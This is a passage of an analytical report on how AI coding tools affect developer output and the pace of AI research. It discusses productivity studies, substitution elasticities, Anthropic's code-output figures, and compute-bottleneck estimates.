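Here θ is the percentage by which a stage's output rises when its input from the previous stage rises by 1%, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between that input and the human work added to it. The values θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25 best fit the autocomplete results, so ρ = −3.

Autocomplete raised lines of code by a factor of 3.28. Putting that into the formula gives factors of 1.54 for files, then 1.30 for commits, 1.19 for pull requests, 1.13 for projects and 1.09 for releases. The measured gain in releases was 10%, close to the formula's 9%.

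With σ this low, even as *G* grows without limit, extra code alone would multiply files by at most 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59, and releases by at most 1.09. Interactive agents raised releases by about 20%, more than this 9% limit. If the model is right, the agents must also help with later stages, such as preparing commits and pull requests, and future tools might speed up those stages further.

The 0.25 is less certain than the pattern in the table. Demirer and colleagues call the model highly stylized and treat the exercise as suggestive. They assumed the same θ and σ at every stage and fitted them to results for a single tool from 2022. They also held human work at each stage fixed, although a developer who saves time on coding could spend it on reviewing.

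The low estimate of σ comes largely from the steep drop between lines and files. If AI simply made code longer, part of that drop isn't real and the true σ is higher than estimated. Demirer and colleagues reply that autocomplete users approve each suggestion, but people can approve needlessly long code.

### How far to trust the GitHub results

Developers may have adopted AI tools just as they were getting busier, which would inflate the estimated gains, possibly including the 6.2% from the company trials. To estimate this bias, Demirer and colleagues repeated the analysis for two products without AI. GitHub Pro subscribers had no clear lasting gain in commits, while adopters of Docker, a tool for packaging software, gained 23%. Docker may itself make people more productive, so 23% may overstate the bias. Subtracting it from the 109% gain for interactive agents still leaves 86%.

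Demirer and colleagues also consider their autocomplete estimate consistent with the company trials that Cui and colleagues analysed, but the results match only loosely. Demirer and colleagues estimate 36% more commits and 11% more pull requests, while the trials found 14% more commits and 26% more pull requests, with wide margins of error.

Releases are an imperfect measure of finished work. Most developers in the sample had none in the weeks before adoption, so that part of the analysis excludes them. One release may contain far more than another, and software that a company uses internally may never have a public release. The average for interactive agents also covers very different results, with a gain of 29% for Claude Code users and almost none for users of OpenAI's Codex.

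The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from 79% to 86%. Either many of the extra apps are poor, or users have no more time than before to discover them.

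### Evidence from inside companies

Data from Microsoft's own engineers provide a check on the results from public code. In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) studied the company's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, agents that developers run by typing commands. They estimated how many pull requests engineers who used either tool in the second week of January 2026 would have merged without it, based on colleagues who never used either.

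Adopters merged 24% more pull requests over almost four months (interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain did not clearly fade during that time. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a false rollout date in October 2025 and found no effect, as expected.

The 24% is much lower than the 65% that Demirer and colleagues found for interactive agents. Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot, including an agent, in their editors, so the 24% measures only what the new tools added. The study also left out people who rarely merged code, the group with the largest percentage gains on GitHub.

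The two studies differ on which tool helps more. On GitHub, Claude Code users had much larger gains than users of Copilot's interactive agent. At Microsoft, engineers merged 25% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI and 11% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. The differences in gains may depend more on who uses the tools, and for what, than on the tools themselves.

At Microsoft, experts also merged more when they used the agents. Mid-level engineers merged about 21% more in weeks when they used the agents on three days, and the increase was larger for both junior engineers and senior managers. But these weekly comparisons are weaker evidence than the 24% estimate, because people may use agents more in weeks when their tasks are easier. The researchers work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two tools, and they did not measure code quality.

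In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) looked at finished work in 718 companies, comparing those that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them later or not at all. After companies adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The number of tasks that engineers completed and put into use did not rise significantly, and the data rule out an increase above 12%. The tasks had not become larger, judging by how long a statistical model predicted they would take.

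Code review seems to have been the bottleneck. Reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Finished work may still have risen by as much as 12%, about half the gain in pull requests.

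## How much does faster coding speed up research?

Code review held back the companies that Chen and Stratton studied. In AI research, the slow step could also be choosing experiments, interpreting results or waiting for chips. Economists disagree about how much a slow step limits overall progress once the other steps get faster. Their disagreement matters little for the modest gains in the company trials, but a great deal for the gains AI companies reported in 2026.

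### The weak-link argument

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled the economy as a set of tasks that substitute poorly for one another. The tasks machines take over become cheaper, and spending moves to the ones that remain. Growth then depends on the tasks that are essential but hard to improve. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) applies the same idea to AI research, citing later work by Jones. If AI agents help with only some parts of research, running more of them adds less and less unless the human work grows too.

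Daron Acemoglu reached a similarly cautious conclusion with a simpler method in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on those tasks, and predicted a productivity gain of under 1% over ten years. The earlier calculation for Google's trial, where coding was half of the work, follows the same logic.

Economists who expect more from AI reply that people and computing power shift towards the tasks AI makes easier. A researcher who can get code with almost no effort might test five versions of an idea instead of spending a day deciding which is best. AI may also start to help with the slow step. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that human review became a bottleneck as staff produced more code, and that an automated reviewer now reads every proposed change. A retrospective test found that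 it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines the two views. Its model treats research tasks as poor substitutes for one another, but the share that only humans can do shrinks as AI improves. Whether those tasks hold back progress depends on how quickly AI takes them over.

### From coding to research

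Kwa's formula for researcher uplift puts numbers on the dispute:

*U* = [β*g*^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)).

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, *g* is the coding speedup, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between code and the rest of research. The formula assumes that AI speeds up only coding and that researchers divide their time in the most productive way.

If σ = 0, research needs code and other work in fixed proportions, and the formula reduces to *U* = 1 / (β/*g* + 1 − β). This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up one part of it. As σ approaches 1, the formula approaches *U* = *g*^β, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case.

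If β is 0.5, *U* cannot exceed 2 with σ = 0, or 4 with σ = 0.5, even if coding takes no time. With σ = 1, *U* has no upper limit. But σ makes little difference when the coding speedup is small. Google's *g* of 1.27 gives a *U* of 1.12 with σ = 0 and 1.13 with σ = 1.

Estimating research progress from *U* requires an assumption about compute. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suggests that algorithmic progress grows roughly as *U*^0.55 × *C*^0.45, where *C* is the compute available for experiments. With compute fixed, progress grows as *U*^0.55. The table applies this to the trials, with β = 0.5 and σ between 0 and 1 where the input is a coding speedup. The results are illustrative because no trial measured research progress.

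| Trial | Input | Researcher uplift, *U* | Research progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | *g* = 2.26 | 1.39–1.50 | 1.20–1.25 |
| Google | *g* = 1.27 | 1.12–1.13 | 1.06–1.07 |
| METR, early 2025 | *g* = 0.84 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.95 |
| Cui and colleagues, counting pull requests as code (σ = 1) | *M* = 1.26 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| Cui and colleagues, counting pull requests as all output | *U* = 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.14 |

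The range for Peng's trial reflects only the choice of σ. Using the experiment's confidence interval for *g*, 1.3 to 9, would widen the range to about 1.06 to 1.8. The exponent is also uncertain. Greenblatt considers 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and with those values a *U* of 1.50 gives progress of 1.13 or 1.33. The METR figure assumes that researchers would keep using tools that slowed them down. They might do so for a while if, like the developers in that trial, they believed the tools were helping.

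### What eight times as much code implies

The trials tested tools that AI companies have long since replaced. For newer tools, Kwa used Anthropic's code output instead in a July 2026 essay. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Kwa asked how large *U* must be if the extra code is as good as the old.

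The answer follows from how researchers spend their time. If they choose how much of it to spend coding so as to produce the most value, then

*M* = *g*^σ / *U*^(σ−1).

With *M* = 8, β = 0.5 and σ = 1, *U* is √8, or about 2.8. Changing σ changes *U* little near *M* = 8, because two effects almost cancel. If code is a poor substitute for other work, extra code is worth less, but researchers would also spend less time coding. AI must then have sped up coding by more than eightfold to raise code output eightfold, which frees time for other work. If code is a good substitute, extra code is worth more, but researchers would spend more time on it, and a smaller speedup explains the same output.

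Kwa also used the eightfold increase to argue against very low values of σ. With σ = 0, output could at most double, because code beyond what the other work could absorb would have no use. With σ = 0.3, an eightfold increase would require coding to be 114 times faster and take up only 3.5% of researchers' time. Kwa therefore thinks σ is at least 0.5, well above the 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues fitted to public code. But someone who trusts the low σ could instead conclude that much of Anthropic's new code is worth little.

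Kwa accepts that the estimate could fail in three ways:

- **Verbosity.** AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's first trial, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI.
- **Barely useful code.** Much of the new code may add little, such as a complete rework of a project's statistics for one quick check.
- **Poor use of time.** Researchers may spend more time on code because AI has made it fun or convenient, even when other work would be more valuable.

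Kwa estimates *U* at 2.3 to 2.7 if AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code, and at 1.8 to 2.1 after also correcting for verbosity. Kwa doubts that verbosity explains most of the increase in code output, because output per person more than tripled between late 2025 and mid-2026, when AI was already writing most of the code. Kwa's overall estimate is about 2.5, but Kwa notes that others at METR disagree. Nate Rush, a colleague, argued that if AI code is 1.5 times as verbose and about half of it has very little value, the real increase in output is closer to 2.5-fold, which would make *U* about 1.6 at σ = 1.

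### Forty-five times as much code

In October 2026 Infobae reported a much larger figure from Anthropic's securities filing, in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*. Engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Kwa's equations, with β still at 0.5, now give very different answers depending on σ:

| σ | *U* if *M* = 8 | *U* if *M* = 45 | Coding speedup needed for *M* = 45 | Share of time spent coding |
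|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 | 550 | 4% |
| 1 | 2.83 | 6.7 | 45 | 50% |
| 2 | 2.91 | 12.2 | 23 | 96% |

The effects that cancelled at eightfold output no longer do. For σ near 1, raising σ by a small amount Δσ changes the logarithm of *U* by about

β(1 − β) × [(ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*] × Δσ.

The coefficient of Δσ is 0.02 when *M* = 8 and 0.86 when *M* = 45, so the result is about forty times as sensitive to σ in the second case.

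Both ends of the table are hard to believe. A 550-fold speedup would cut a two-hour coding task to 13 seconds of a person's time, while σ = 2 would leave engineers almost no time for anything but code. The values in between still span a wide range. Lines of code are also probably not comparable with those written in 2024. Anthropic's two figures imply that output per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter, and Kwa had warned that code could become more bloated once people no longer had time to read it. The 45-fold figure is therefore a poor basis for calculating *U*, though it is good evidence that AI now writes a huge amount of code at Anthropic.

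### Fourfold productivity without doubled progress

Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams in March 2026. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. In the model's April system card, which describes its abilities and risks, Anthropic reported this estimate but judged that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress.

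By Greenblatt's formula, a fourfold *U* speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 2.15. He attributes about two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to larger training runs. Faster researchers don't make training runs larger, so only the algorithmic share speeds up, and overall progress speeds up by a factor of 2/3 × 2.15 + 1/3, or about 1.75.

Redwood Research also objected that Anthropic had not explained what "productivity" meant in the survey, and Greenblatt thought a true fourfold uplift very unlikely. His own guess was about 1.55-fold. The system card estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift about ten times larger than the one observed, or roughly 40-fold if the survey measured *U*. In Greenblatt's model, about 5.3-fold is enough, and by his account the figure in the AI Futures Project's model is about eightfold. If a 40-fold uplift merely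 doubled progress, the exponent on *U* would have to be about 0.25, which is lower than any value he finds plausible.

Anthropic later wrote that the true uplift in March was probably somewhat below four. It has not published a model that explains the factor of ten.

Other company figures measure how much work AI does rather than how much faster research goes. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used ratings by its own models to estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. If that work had taken no human time and AI had helped with nothing else, *U* would be 1 / 0.74, or 1.35, with σ = 0. But people still supervised the work Claude led, and AI helped with much of the rest, so the share alone does not determine *U*.

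*Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) reported that OpenAI's research organization was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. But people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI's November follow-up, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), showed how uneven the agents' abilities were. According to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference, the process of running a finished model. Averaging such uneven results can mislead, because if research needs both kinds of work in fixed proportions, the 25% success rate may matter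 more than the 79%.

### Does compute hold researchers back?

Greenblatt uses an exponent of 0.55, assuming that faster researchers can partly make up for a fixed supply of chips. They might plan experiments more carefully, or learn from small experiments what would otherwise take large ones. People who expect compute to be a bottleneck reply that promising ideas must eventually be tested in large experiments that use a lot of compute, however quickly someone writes the code.

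Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. This is different from the elasticity between code and other research. They measured how much more compute per employee the companies used as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. A strong shift towards compute would suggest that researchers and compute substitute easily for each other.

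Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 between researchers' work and raw compute, which means that one can easily substitute for the other. But the largest models had grown so much that a test at nearly full scale had become more expensive, even though each calculation was cheaper. When they counted such tests instead of raw compute, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that faster researchers achieve nothing without more large experiments.

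The estimated research speedup depends heavily on which of these results is used. With Kwa's *U* of 2.83, fixed compute, and a weight of 0.55 on researchers, research speeds up by a factor of 1.92 if the elasticity is 2.58, by 1.77 if it is 1, and not at all if it is zero.

The data are not sufficient to choose between them. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they warn that it could make the near-zero estimate badly wrong.

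Past growth in compute and labour provides another argument against a hard limit. Between 2012 and 2025, the compute available for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, while research labour grew by perhaps three or four. If the two were very poor substitutes, labour should have become the only bottleneck and companies would have little use for more chips, but they keep buying them. Those who believe in a compute bottleneck reply that the number of large experiments a company can run has barely grown, because the models have grown too.

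A thought experiment challenges that defence. If a company with OpenAI's chips but researchers who think ten times more slowly would make much slower progress, it would be a strange coincidence for the benefit of speed to run out at exactly the pace of today's researchers. A complete bottleneck at today's pace is therefore hard to believe, but returns could still fall steeply somewhat above it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) likewise calls the evidence on compute mixed.

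### Reasoning backwards from faster progress

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also provides evidence about progress itself. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and compared how fast the company's models had improved on an index of many benchmarks before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the central estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

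Anthropic said publicly in August that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below 2.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates the researcher uplift needed to double the pace of AI progress. Algorithms are only one source of progress, so they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, researchers' uplift must be the square of that, or a factor of about 4 to 9. Because discoveries get harder as researchers use up the easy ones, Cotra suggests the uplift needed by now may be about 10. Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12.

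This calculation is very sensitive to the rate it starts from. If AI caused all of the acceleration, then with Greenblatt's constants a rate of 1.9 implies a *U* of about 4.7, while a rate of 1.4 implies 2.4.

How much compute researchers had also matters. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. But compute for experiments is a separate input. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more experiment compute, and that accounting for this lowers AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. For example, if Anthropic had twice as much experiment compute as its earlier trend implied, the *U* needed for a rate of 1.9 would fall from 4.7 to 2.7. Some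 of the extra progress would still be an indirect result of AI, but the AI R&D progress multiplier does not count it.

OpenAI's figures add to the doubts. In September, OpenAI reported that experiments per active experimenter had reached a record in August, but noted that its compute had also grown significantly. The forum user Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, read the charts in the November report as showing about eight times as much code per contributor but a nearly level number of experiments per researcher. The experiments may have become larger or better chosen, which a count would not show. If not, OpenAI's researchers are writing far more code per experiment, and writing code no longer limits how many experiments they can run.
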